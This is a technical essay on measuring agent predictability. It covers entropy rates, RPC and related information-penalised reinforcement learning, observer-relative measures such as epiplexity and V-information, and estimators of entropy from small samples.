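Papers about agents use "compressible" for three properties. A record of behavior is compressible if it contains regularities. A policy is compressible if a short description specifies it. A policy can also be called compressed if it uses little information from its inputs, even if its record and description are long.

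| Agent | Record of 10,000 steps | Policy's description | Information from inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin agent | 10,000 bits | Short | 0 bits per step |
| Two-state robot | 5,575 bits | Short | 0 bits per step |
| Responsive robot | 5,575 bits | Short | 0.56 bits per step |
| Agent following a list of 10,000 random turns | 10,000 bits for the first run, almost none for repeats | About 10,000 bits | 0 bits per step |

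The compressibility of an agent's action record, unlike the simplicity of its policy or the size of its model, directly measures how well someone watching the actions can predict them. An agent that chooses each action by flipping a fair coin has a very simple policy and uses no input, yet nothing can compress its record. An agent built on a language model with many gigabytes of parameters may make the same tool call every time, in which case its record compresses to almost nothing.

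### Robust Predictable Control

The main experiment on limiting the information a policy takes from its inputs is by Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*. Their method, RPC, has three parts that learn together. An encoder φ turns each observation s into a summary z, a policy chooses the action a from the summary alone, and a model m predicts the next summary from the current summary and action. The agent maximizes its reward within an information budget C:

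maximize E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[I(s₁, s₂, …; z₁, z₂, …)] ≤ C

The mutual information is hard to calculate, so RPC limits an upper bound on it, which is the discounted sum of a cost at each step:

log φ(zₜ | sₜ) − log m(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

RPC penalizes the agent only for information in each new summary that the model had not already predicted. Earlier methods compressed each observation separately, so they penalized predictable information too. For the responsive robot, suppose the summary records only whether its path is clear. Encoding each summary separately takes at least 0.65 bits per step on average, while predicting it from the previous one reduces this to 0.56 bits. The robot could also reduce it to zero by moving to an empty hall. RPC agents can likewise use fewer bits by learning to predict better or by going where prediction is easier.

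Eysenbach and colleagues compared RPC with three earlier ways of compressing observations on simulated robots, including two tasks where the agent saw only images. RPC earned more reward for the same number of bits per observation on almost all tasks. On a two-legged walker, with 0.3 bits per observation, RPC scored 3,562. A baseline with a recurrent network, which can remember earlier observations, scored 1,978, and the other two scored about 530 each.

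In simulated traffic, agents with tight budgets also overtook fewer cars. When the simulation banned overtaking, they kept a larger distance from the car ahead. In that second task, agents used more bits per observation when another car was within 15 meters, so staying farther back let them use fewer bits.

RPC agents also coped better than the baselines when the experimenters withheld many of their observations, because the model could fill in the missing summaries. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that an agent working entirely from its model loses at most R_max √(C/2) in reward, where R_max is the highest possible total. But with positive rewards no agent can lose more than R_max, so the guarantee is informative only if C is below 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, for the whole run. An agent using 0.3 bits per observation reaches that limit in about ten steps, so the experiments are stronger evidence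 of robustness than the theorem. The main drawback, which Eysenbach and colleagues consider probably unavoidable, is that agents using few bits often earn less reward on the tasks they trained on.

"Robust Predictable Control" (RPC) argues that an agent that saves bits will prefer predictable states, so its behavior "will be easier to model." The driving results make this plausible, but the main experiments measured reward, information and robustness, not how well an outside observer could predict the agent. Testing predictability with RPC's own model favors the agent, because it learned to avoid situations where that model failed.

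The claim also doesn't follow from the objective. The coin agent takes no information from its inputs, so it meets any budget while being as unpredictable as possible. In RPC, a random summary uses none of the budget if the model predicts the same probabilities it was drawn from, however spread out they are. Eysenbach and colleagues show that a special case of their objective is *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, which gives agents a bonus for acting randomly.

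### What later work made of it

Jarne Ornia and colleagues credit RPC with explicitly linking information penalties to predictable behavior, but they penalize the entropy rate itself. Saanum and colleagues compressed actions instead of observations. They penalized one agent for each bit that a new action added to an LZ4-compressed record of its actions. Another agent used a neural network that learned to predict its next action from its previous ones.

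On eight simulated tasks, the LZ4 agent learned at least as fast as soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. The agent with the learned predictor got about 75% as much reward as the LZ4 agent on several walking and running tasks, but it had the highest reward per bit of action entropy on five of the eight tasks. It held some joints still and switched others between two extremes. Saanum and colleagues compare these reward results to RPC, where a learned model also led to lower reward but more reward per bit.

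They acknowledge that the choice of compressor determines which behavior the agent favors. A sufficiently powerful sequence model could learn to predict complicated behavior, so an agent could keep the penalty low without acting simply. They suggest adding the description length of the model's parameters to the penalty, which would make it a two-part code.

You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, tested RPC again with 20 training runs per task, alongside SAC and a new method called TERL. Higher scores are better:

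| Task | SAC | RPC | TERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 Walk | 85 | 26 | 137 |
| Hopper Stand | 683 | 568 | 920 |
| Walker Walk | 962 | 940 | 972 |
| Cheetah Run | 811 | 772 | 842 |
| Humanoid Walk | 317 | 53 | 479 |
| Quadruped Walk | 738 | 842 | 918 |

RPC's average was below SAC's on five of the six tasks. You et al. argue that RPC agents choose their actions using too little information about their state. The RPC results come from You et al.'s own implementation, but the original code also did worse than SAC on every task.

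TERL instead rewards actions that a second network can predict from the previous action and summaries of the current and next states. The next state comes after the action, so it can reveal a choice that nobody could have predicted, as the wall colors did for the coin agent. An agent can therefore get a low TERL penalty merely because its actions have visible effects.

You et al. also measured predictability without that network. They rounded records of states and actions to one decimal place and compressed them with bzip2, another general-purpose compressor. TERL's files were the smallest on average across five tasks. On Walker Walk, raising the weight of its penalty from 0.001 to 0.01 roughly halved the file size. Bzip2 played no part in training the agents, so it is a fairer measure than a model that learned alongside them. But the files contained states as well as actions, so their size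 also reflects how regularly the robot's body moved.

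## Stating the observer's knowledge and computing power

A compressor such as bzip2 can shorten a log only by using regularities it can find in a reasonable time. Cryptographers try to design sequences whose regularities no practical program can find. An agent that uses such a sequence to choose its actions follows an exact rule, yet its behavior looks random to anyone who lacks the secret number that generates the sequence. Such an agent is therefore a good test of whether a predictability score can depend only on the agent.

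### An agent with a secret key

Suppose an agent chooses among four corridors at every step. Its designer gave it a *key*, a secret, randomly chosen number with 128 binary digits. To choose a corridor, the agent encrypts the step number with the key and looks at the first two binary digits of the result, where 00 means the first corridor, 01 the second, and so on. A program like this, which stretches a short random key into a long random-looking sequence, is called a *pseudorandom generator*. Finzi and colleagues describe the same construction in JAX, a machine-learning library that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

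Someone who has the key can repeat the encryption and predict every choice, so the entropy rate is zero.

An observer with unlimited computing power predicts almost as well without the key as with it. The key determines the whole record, so a million steps carry at most 128 bits. The observer starts with 2^128 possible keys, and each choice it sees rules out about three quarters of those that remain. About 256 keys are left after 60 steps, and after 70 steps the true key is almost certainly the only one. The observer has about 2 bits of surprise at each of the first 64 steps or so and almost none afterward, so the entropy rate is again zero.

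No real observer can search 2^128 keys. A computer that tested a billion billion keys per second would need up to 11 trillion years. So if the generator is secure, each step carries about 2 bits for any observer with realistic computing power who lacks the key, as if the agent had rolled a fair four-sided die.

Knowledge and computing power can partly replace each other. Suppose 88 of the key's 128 binary digits leak. That leaves about 1.1 trillion possible keys, which a computer testing a billion per second can try in 18 minutes. If the agent acts once a second, it takes about 1,100 steps in that time. An observer with this computer accumulates up to 2,200 bits of surprise before finding the key, and none afterward. But if the whole run lasts only a minute, the leak probably won't help, because the observer is unlikely to find the key before the run ends.

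| Observer | Surprise over a million steps (bits) | Average per step (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Has the key | 0 | 0 |
| Has no key but unlimited computing power | At most 128 | At most 0.00013 |
| Lacks 40 digits of the key and tests a billion keys per second | Up to about 2,200 | About 0.002 |
| Has no key and any feasible computer | About 2,000,000 | About 2 |

The same problem affects the two-state robot if it makes its random choices with software, as most agents do. Its entropy rate of 0.56 bits per step assumes truly random choices. If they come from a generator with a 128-bit key, a run of any length has at most 128 bits of entropy, and an observer with unlimited computing power could work out the key after about 230 steps. The robot's true entropy rate is then zero. The rate remains 0.56 bits per step for an observer with feasible computing power who knows the policy but not the key.

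### The security of the generator is unproved

Nobody has proved that secure pseudorandom generators exist. Under the standard definition, a generator is secure if no polynomial-time program can distinguish its output from truly random digits with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no such program can predict the next digit noticeably better than chance. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. The definition concerns what happens as keys get longer, so it doesn't strictly cover a single 128-bit key. In practice, calling a particular generator "secure" means that cryptographers have tried hard to break it and failed.

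A proof of security would also settle whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Anyone with a candidate key can check it by rerunning the agent. If P equaled NP, finding the key would also take only polynomial time, and no generator could be secure. But P could differ from NP even if no secure generator exists. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on *Computational Complexity*, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, says the question was still open on December 3, 2026, and advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

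AI did overturn a related assumption in October 2026. The *exponential time hypothesis* held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n variables, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm from OpenAI whose running time is roughly

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

An observer could write the search for the agent's key as a problem of this kind, but the new running time is only slightly below exponential. If the unstated constants are 1, a problem with a million variables would take about 2^967,000 steps instead of 2^1,000,000. Testing every possible key takes only 2^128 steps. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) covers 722 other manuscripts from OpenAI. One proves that programs with very little memory gain nothing from random choices, but none helps settle whether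 P equals NP.

News about deployed cryptography is more worrying. On December 2, 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed three days later that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and withheld their methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the government hadn't named the affected systems by December 4 and that outside experts suspect RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

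Both are public-key systems, which depend on problems with a lot of mathematical structure, such as factoring large numbers. The agent in the example needs only a symmetric cipher, which uses one secret key and scrambles its input in many rounds. Cook (2026) writes in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that symmetric ciphers have "a high ratio of muddle to mathematics" and that few people expect a mathematical breakthrough to threaten them.

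AES-128, a version of the most widely used symmetric cipher, is the natural choice for a 128-bit key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an improved attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds. The attack works on seven rounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, and the full AES-128 has ten. Nothing public therefore contradicts the figure of 2 bits for an agent that uses full AES-128. An agent whose generator relies on elliptic curves would be a riskier case. The figure should be reported with a date, because what counts as a feasible attack can change within months.

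### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues build the limit on computing power into the measure itself. They use a two-part code but allow only models that run within T steps. A model P is a program that can both calculate the probability of any record and generate sample records within that time. For a random record X, the best model P* is the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

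Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the average surprise it leaves. The two parts of the minimum are separate scores:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

*Time-bounded entropy*, H_T, is the amount of information in the record that an observer with this computing budget cannot predict. *Epiplexity*, S_T, is the amount of structure the same observer can extract. If the observer can use only the four models compared earlier, the 10,000-step record of the two-state robot has an epiplexity of 13 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 5,575 bits, not counting the software the models share.

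For the agent with the secret key, Finzi and colleagues prove that time-bounded entropy is nearly as high as possible. If a generator stretches k random digits into n, and no polynomial-time program can detect the difference from true randomness with an advantage above ε, then

H_Poly > n − 2 − nε

A million choices among four corridors take two million binary digits to record. With an advantage of one in a billion, the time-bounded entropy is more than 1,999,997 bits, while the Shannon entropy is 128 bits. Epiplexity stays close to a small constant because the best feasible model is a very short program that assigns all four corridors equal probability.

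This works only if the record X is random. If an evaluator applies the definition to one agent with a fixed key, the best model is a short, fast program with that key written into it, and the time-bounded entropy is zero. Nobody could find that program, but the time limit applies only to running a model, not to finding it. Kolmogorov complexity with a time limit has the same weakness. To get 2 bits per step, the evaluator has to average over all the keys the designer might have picked, which amounts to stating that the observer doesn't know the key.

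### Estimating both from training curves

Searching all programs is impossible, so Finzi and colleagues use prequential coding with neural networks instead. A network's average surprise at new data, or *loss*, usually falls as it learns. The loss that remains at the end, multiplied by the size of the dataset, estimates the time-bounded entropy. The area between the loss curve and this final level estimates the epiplexity:

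S ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ))

where Zᵢ is the data at training step i, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that data, and P_M is the final network.

Suppose a network learning to predict the two-state robot starts with even odds, at a loss of 1 bit per step, and reaches 0.56 bits after 100 steps. If the loss falls in a straight line, the area between the loss curve and its final value is ½ × 100 × 0.44 = 22 bits. For the agent with the secret key, the loss would stay at 2 bits per step, so the area would be zero. For an agent that always repeats one action, the area would be small because the loss drops to zero almost at once. Epiplexity, like predictive information, is therefore low at both extremes.

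The budget covers training as well as prediction. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and using it on a dataset of M tokens takes about 2NM. The evaluator tries different network sizes and amounts of training within the budget and keeps the combination with the lowest total of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. Counting training in the budget solves the problem of the fixed key, because training a network to find the key would far exceed the budget.

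The area is only a rough estimate of epiplexity. It is the difference between two upper bounds, so it need not be an upper bound itself. A more rigorous method, *requential coding*, trains a student network on artificial data from a teacher network and adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them at each step, but it takes two to ten times as long as the area method. The area method typically gives values several times larger than requential coding does, although the two rank datasets similarly. Epiplexity is therefore better suited to comparing agents than to describing a single agent.

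### Three simple rules with very different scores

Finzi and colleagues tested their measures on *cellular automata*, rows of cells that are each either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbors. They started from random rows of 64 cells and applied one rule 48 times. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using datasets of 100 million tokens. The first row determines the final one, so the Shannon conditional entropy of the final row given the first is zero for every rule.

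| Rule | What the models learned | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Almost perfect prediction, very quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Nothing | Maximal, or about 1 bit per cell | None |
| 54 | Steady but slow improvement | Medium | High |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbor's value, so 48 steps only shift the pattern by 48 cells. Rule 54 produces recognizable shapes that move and collide, and a model can learn how they behave without calculating every step.

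The rule 30 experiment measured how unpredictable the rule is to language models trained in this way, so it is weaker evidence about computing power than it seems. Applying the rule takes 64 × 48 = 3,072 simple updates, which an ordinary computer finishes in well under a second. A short program that did this would predict the final row perfectly, so under the formal definition the time-bounded entropy is zero for any budget that allows those updates. Finzi and colleagues present their procedures as estimating upper bounds and proxies, and because training never produced such a program, the upper bound here is as far from the true value as it can be.

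The length of the forecast also matters. In other tests, similar models did learn to predict rule 30 over four and eight steps. In the four-step test, Finzi and colleagues hid some of the 32 starting cells. With h cells hidden, the loss eventually fell to its minimum of h bits, but the computing power needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. The models appeared to try all 2^h possibilities and discard those that didn't fit, as an observer might when searching for the missing digits of a key.

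More computing power usually lowers time-bounded entropy and raises epiplexity, because a larger network finds more structure. The cellular automaton Rule 54 was an exception. Beyond a certain compute budget, a network that applied the rule one step at a time did better than one that predicted the final row directly, and epiplexity dropped sharply. If the same holds for agents, an observer who can simulate an agent exactly needs to learn less about its habits than one who can't.

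### Naming the predictors instead of the budget

An earlier approach avoids the gap between all fast programs and the ones that training can find. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) begins with encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans even if nobody can read them. Its alternative, *predictive V-information*, counts only what a stated family of predictors V can use. If X is what the observer sees and Y is what happens, the *V-entropy* is the lowest average surprise that any predictor f in the family achieves:

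H_V(Y | X) = min E[−log₂ f(Y | X)], over all f in V

The V-information is how much seeing X reduces it:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The courier robot, which always drives in blocks of even length, shows how the family affects the score:

| Family of predictors | V-entropy of the next step (bits) | V-information from the past (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the past | 0.92 | 0 |
| See the last step | 0.87 | 0.04 |
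| See the last two steps | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| See the whole past, with no other limit | 0.67 | 0.25 |

A family can also restrict how predictors combine information. Suppose an agent turns left if two lights match and right if they differ, and each light is on half the time, independently of the other. A predictor that adds up a separate contribution from each light does no better than guessing, so the V-entropy is 1 bit, while one that compares the lights is always right. Both need hardly any computing power, so a time limit would not distinguish them.

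*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) contrasts V-information, which depends on direction, with mutual information, which is the same in both directions. The secret key and a long record of the agent's choices have 128 bits of mutual information. A feasible observer can use all 128 bits to predict the choices from the key, but almost none to infer the key from the choices. Decrypting a message also increases its usable information, although processing data never increases Shannon's mutual information.

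*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also defines the measure for single events, where it can be negative. Suppose the two-state robot has just driven. An observer who saw that step gives waiting a probability of 0.1, while one who knows only the long-run frequencies gives it 1/6. If the robot then waits, the first observer's prediction was worse by log₂(1/6 ÷ 0.1) = 0.74 bits. On average, seeing the last step improves the prediction by 0.09 bits.

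V-entropy doesn't penalize predictors for their size, whereas the criterion for the best time-bounded model penalizes length. Otherwise the two approaches are compatible. Finzi and colleagues note that their definition also works with a stated family of models instead of a time limit.

### Whether predictability belongs to the agent

Shannon's entropy is arguably a fact about the process once an evaluator has fixed the action alphabet, the environment and the observer's information. If two people calculate different values for the coin agent, at least one of them is wrong. No advance in computing will let an observer who sees only the coin agent's past turns average less than one bit of surprise. A better attack on the cipher, however, could bring the 2 bits for the agent with the secret key close to zero.

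Critics can reply that such a fact doesn't matter if no real observer can use it. The agent with the secret key has an entropy rate of zero, and an agent that rolls a four-sided die has a rate of 2 bits. No feasible test can distinguish their logs, because such a test would break the generator. The agent with the key also has the same Shannon entropy rate as the fixed agent, which anyone can predict after watching it for a morning.

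Which of two agents is more predictable can depend on the observer's computing power. An observer with unlimited computing power finds the agent with the key more predictable than the coin agent (0 bits compared with 1), but the same observer with a feasible computer finds it less predictable (2 bits compared with 1). No single score can therefore rank the two agents correctly in both cases.

The Shannon entropy rate can matter even when observers can't reach it. Suppose a security robot must vary its route unpredictably and uses a cipher to choose it. The operator has good reason to care that the robot's entropy rate is zero, because the key could leak, or an opponent could store a record of the robot's movements until someone breaks the cipher. Choosing the route with a die would avoid both risks because a die has no key. A worker who wants to know where the robot will go next has no reason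 to care that the rate is zero.

Finzi and colleagues agree with the critics and write that "information is observer dependent." The measure is still objective once an evaluator declares a class of observers. The process then determines the lowest average surprise that any of them can achieve, and everyone who accepts the class should calculate the same value. A safe's burglary rating is objective in the same way, since it gives the number of minutes the safe withstands a stated set of tools. Shannon's entropy also assumes an observer, one with unlimited computing power. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* calls V-information an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information," because allowing every possible function as a predictor recovers Shannon's measure.

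This middle position is the most convincing, but it has two weaknesses. One is that the evaluator chooses the class of observers and could choose one that gives an agent a better score. For Kolmogorov complexity, the invariance theorem ensures that the choice of programming language has a negligible effect per step in long records. Classes of observers have no such guarantee, and moving from feasible to unlimited computing power changes the score of the agent with the key by about 2 bits per step, however long the record is.

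The other weakness is that the best predictor in a large class may be as hard to find as Shannon's limit. The Rule 30 example showed that training can miss a perfect predictor that runs almost instantly. A trained predictor therefore gives only an upper limit on the score for the class of all programs within a budget, and proving that no program in the class does better could require settling questions as hard as whether P equals NP. Small classes don't have this problem. If the predictors see only the last two steps, an evaluator with enough data can find the best one by counting how often each action follows each pair of steps.

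An evaluator should specify a class of observers whose best member someone can find in practice, and state what those observers know, how much computing they may use and when they must predict. Reporting scores for several classes shows whether the ranking of agents depends on the class chosen. The impatient robot, which never waits twice in a row, scores 0.67 bits for every observer who sees at least its last step. The courier scores 0.87 bits for an observer who sees one step, and its score approaches 0.67 as the observer's memory grows. The impatient robot's score is never higher than the courier's, so it is at least as predictable whichever of these observers the evaluator chooses.

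## Estimating the scores from a limited number of runs

Counting how often each action follows each history works only with enough data, and evaluators rarely have much. Yagubyan and Mehta ran each task ten times, and Rabanser and colleagues ran each one five times. An evaluator who can read a model's token probabilities avoids much of the problem, but some commercial providers don't reveal them, so evaluators of those models have only the recorded runs.

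### The plug-in estimate

The *plug-in estimate* treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and puts them into the entropy formula. Ten runs contain at most ten different trajectories, so the estimate cannot exceed log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. An agent with 20 equally likely trajectories has a true entropy of log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. Ten runs of this agent include about eight different trajectories, and the plug-in estimate averages 2.91 bits.

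The error also hides differences between agents. An agent with 1,000 equally likely trajectories has an entropy of 9.97 bits, but ten runs give an average estimate of 3.31 bits. The true difference of 5.6 bits between the two agents shrinks to 0.4 bits in the estimates.

Short records cause the same problem. About a third of the two-state robot's ten-step records contain only driving, and each of these gives an estimate of zero.

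*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) explains the bias with the identity that splits cross-entropy into a floor and a penalty. If p̂ stands for the observed frequencies and p for the true probabilities,

H(p̂) = H(p̂, p) − D(p̂‖p)

The first term on the right is the average surprise at the recorded runs for someone who knows the true probabilities. Its average over many samples is the true entropy. The second term is never negative, so the plug-in estimate is too low on average. The evaluator calculated the observed frequencies from the recorded runs, so they fit those runs better than the true probabilities do.

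Entropy estimates for language models show the same bias in practice. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, sampled ten answers per question from five models and grouped the answers by meaning. On average, the plug-in entropy was lower than a reference value based on 100 answers and the models' own probabilities. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) found that, for responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the estimate kept rising as the number of samples grew from 4 to 64.

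### The Miller–Madow correction

The *Miller–Madow correction* adds back the approximate average size of the missing term. For K different outcomes in N runs, the corrected estimate in bits is

H(p̂) + (K − 1) / (2N ln 2)

These are the average results for the agent with 20 equally likely trajectories:

| Runs | Different trajectories seen | Plug-in estimate (bits) | With Miller–Madow (bits) | True entropy (bits) |
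|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 2.91 | 3.41 | 4.32 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 3.52 | 3.95 | 4.32 |
| 40 | 17.4 | 3.93 | 4.23 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 4.18 | 4.31 | 4.32 |

With 100 runs, the correction works well but is hardly needed. With ten, the corrected estimate is still almost one bit too low, and it reaches only 3.97 bits even if all ten runs differ. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) calculates that with five samples the correction can't exceed 0.4 nats, or 0.58 bits.

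The formula falls short because K should be the number of possible outcomes, but evaluators usually have to use the number they have seen. The editor of the 1955 volume in which Miller published his formulas warned against using them when the number of observations is close to the number of categories. *Orthographic depth at two scales, with English also matched for lexicon size* (2026) repeats this warning. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) supports it theoretically by showing that if the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of possible outcomes, the worst-case error does not approach zero, with or without the correction.

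Miller–Madow also assumes that observations are independent, but an agent's successive steps are not. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (De Gregorio, Sánchez and Toral, 2023) adds a term for the similarity between neighboring steps. With this term, the estimated bias in the two-state robot's single-step entropy is about 2.3 times the Miller–Madow estimate. The bias is larger because a robot that tends to repeat its actions gives less new information per step, so its record is equivalent to a shorter record of independent steps.

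By contrast, the plug-in estimate of predictive information tends to be too high. Suppose an agent picks one of 16 tools at random at every step, so its past doesn't help predict its future. With a record of 1,000 steps, the estimated mutual information between one step and the next still averages about 0.17 bits, because some tools follow others more often by chance. That is nearly twice the two-state robot's true value of 0.09 bits.

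Subtracting a correction can overshoot. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied the Miller–Madow correction to mutual information, which can't be negative, in an analysis of neural networks. The correction was harmless when the same patterns kept recurring, but with too few repeats it pushed one estimate down to −3.2 bits. An evaluator can at least tell that a negative estimate is wrong. Several more sophisticated corrections failed on the same data without any such sign.

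### Estimating what the runs have missed

Other estimators start from the *missing mass*, the total probability of all trajectories that didn't appear in the sample. The usual estimate is the share of runs whose trajectory occurred only once. If nearly every run produced a unique trajectory, the next run will probably produce a new one too.

The Chao–Shen estimator scales down the observed frequencies so that they sum to one minus the estimated missing mass. It then divides each outcome's contribution to the entropy by the probability that an outcome with that scaled frequency would appear in the sample at least once. Suppose ten runs of the 20-trajectory agent produce six trajectories that occur once and two that occur twice. The estimated missing mass is 6/10, and the true entropy is 4.32 bits, compared with estimates of 2.92 from the plug-in estimator, 3.43 from Miller–Madow and 4.36 from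 Chao–Shen.

That sample was lucky. With one repeated trajectory instead of two, the Chao–Shen estimate rises to 5.49 bits, and with three it falls to 3.64. The plug-in estimate varies less, giving 3.12 and 2.72 bits respectively. In about one sample in 15, all ten runs differ and the Chao–Shen formula becomes zero divided by zero.

This trade-off is general. No estimator of entropy is unbiased for every agent, and *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) found that the estimators with the least bias tended to vary the most when samples were small. The tests used samples of ten from 72 known distributions with 2 to 50 categories. The paper's own method estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of the categories absent from the sample. It assumes a value, reduces the observed frequencies to match, and spreads the remainder over an estimated number of unseen categories. It then calculates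 how much probability ten draws from that distribution would be expected to miss, and chooses the assumed value that matches this result. This method had the lowest average error whenever there were more categories than draws.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues also corrected for unseen answers. On a set of biomedical questions, their correction cut the mean squared error of the ten-answer estimates from 1.6–2.0 to 0.7–0.8, depending on the model. An error of that size is still a problem when comparing two agents on a single question.

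### Counting the contexts

Estimating an entropy rate requires a separate set of probabilities for every history the agent might have. An agent with 16 tools has 16 possible one-step histories, 256 two-step histories and 4,096 three-step histories. Each three-step history has 15 free probabilities, so there are 61,440 probabilities to estimate. If the agent uses all of these histories, an evaluator needs about 443,000 steps to reduce the bias to 0.1 bits, according to the Miller–Madow formula.

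With less data, a long history makes a random agent look almost deterministic. The agent that picks its tools at random has a true rate of 4 bits per step whatever history the observer uses. From 1,000 steps, the plug-in estimates are roughly:

| Steps of history | Contexts to fill | Estimated rate (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 16 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 256 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.2 |

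Most observed three-step histories occur only once. The evaluator has seen just one action follow each, so the estimated uncertainty after it is zero.

Using too short a history causes the opposite error, an entropy estimate that is too high. *Estimating the Entropy Rate of Finite Markov Chains* (Vegetabile, Molet and colleagues, 2017) simulates a two-action process that depends mostly on what happened two steps earlier. The process has an entropy rate of about 0.50 bits, but an evaluator who looks back only one step gets 0.92 bits, no matter how much data there is.

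*Context-tree weighting* averages the predictions of many models that use different lengths of history, favoring those that have predicted the record well, so there is no need to choose one length. The result is a compressed length, so on average it overestimates the rate. *Estimating the Entropy of Binary Time Series* (Gao, Kontoyiannis and Bienenstock, 2008) gives a limit on the excess, which is about 0.017 bits for 1,000 steps of the two-state robot. The limit rises with the number of contexts the process uses, so an agent that needs only a few of its 4,096 possible histories takes much less data to measure than one that needs them all.

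### Why Lempel–Ziv estimates converge slowly

Lempel–Ziv estimators search for repeated stretches of any length, so they don't need a fixed history either. At each step, the evaluator finds the length Λ of the shortest upcoming stretch that has not occurred before. For a record of n steps, the estimate is

h ≈ log₂ n / (average Λ)

Random behavior soon produces a new combination, so Λ is small and the estimate is high.

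These estimates converge slowly because the lengths grow only with the logarithm of the record. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/log n, so halving it means going from 1,000 steps to a million. Gao and colleagues tested two versions on a million symbols from sources with known entropy rates. One version averages the lengths before dividing, as in the formula above, and the other divides at each position and then averages. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true rate:

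| Source | Plug-in, blocks of 20 | Lempel–Ziv, lengths averaged | Lempel–Ziv, ratios averaged | Context-tree weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent symbols | −0.1 | −14.5 | +10.0 | +0.04 |
| Memory of 1 step | −0.8 | −10.4 | +0.7 | +0.02 |
| Memory of 2 steps | +1.7 | −5.3 | −1.6 | +0.02 |
| Memory of 10 steps | +10.0 | −2.7 | +6.2 | +0.8 |

The random variation between repetitions was below 1% in every case. An evaluator who repeated a Lempel–Ziv estimate on fresh data would therefore get nearly the same wrong answer and might take the agreement as evidence that the estimate was correct.

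Lempel–Ziv estimates are usually too high on the shorter records typical of behavioral research. Vegetabile and colleagues simulated agents with eight possible actions for 50 to 10,000 steps, and the estimates were too high for agents with low or medium entropy rates. This happens because the formula uses log₂ n throughout, as if n earlier steps were available for comparison at every point. Far fewer are available near the start of the record, so new combinations appear sooner than the formula assumes. An agent that always takes the same action scores at least 0.13 bits per step on a record of 100 steps, although its true rate is zero.

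For nearly random agents, the estimates were too low, even in records of 50,000 steps. Vegetabile and colleagues suggest that this is because Λ must be a whole number. In a record of 1,000 steps, their most random agent needs an average Λ of 3.44 to give the right rate, but stretches of two or three actions have usually occurred already, so most values of Λ are four or five. A Lempel–Ziv estimate can thus make predictable agents look less predictable and unpredictable agents look more predictable, which brings their scores closer together.

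### Rodent mothers and the choice of estimator

Vegetabile and colleagues also applied the methods to real animals. Six rodent mothers had too little bedding and nesting material, and six controls had the normal amount. Observers recorded seven activities, such as nursing and nest building, and the analysis used only the changes from one activity to another. With six animals in each group, a difference is significant at the 5% level if the t statistic is above 2.23 or below -2.23.

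| Estimator | Stressed mothers (bits) | Control mothers (bits) | Size of t statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov, one step of history | 1.90 | 1.72 | 2.93 |
| Markov, two steps of history | 1.54 | 1.34 | 2.99 |
| Lempel–Ziv | 1.72 | 1.64 | 1.44 |

According to both Markov estimators, stress made the mothers less predictable. The Lempel–Ziv estimator shows no significant difference in the same records. Its estimate of the gap between the groups is about half as large, as expected from the simulations.

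The two-step result is less convincing than its t statistic suggests. Seven activities that never follow themselves give 42 two-step histories and 210 free probabilities, while the records averaged only 357 changes of activity for the control mothers and 637 for the stressed mothers. If the animals used every possible sequence, the Miller–Madow formula would put the bias at about −0.42 bits for the controls and −0.24 for the stressed mothers. The difference in record length alone could then account for 0.19 of the 0.20-bit difference between the groups. The animals probably used fewer sequences, so the actual bias is likely smaller. With one step of history, the same calculation accounts for only 0.03 of the 0.18-bit difference, so the one-step estimates are better evidence.

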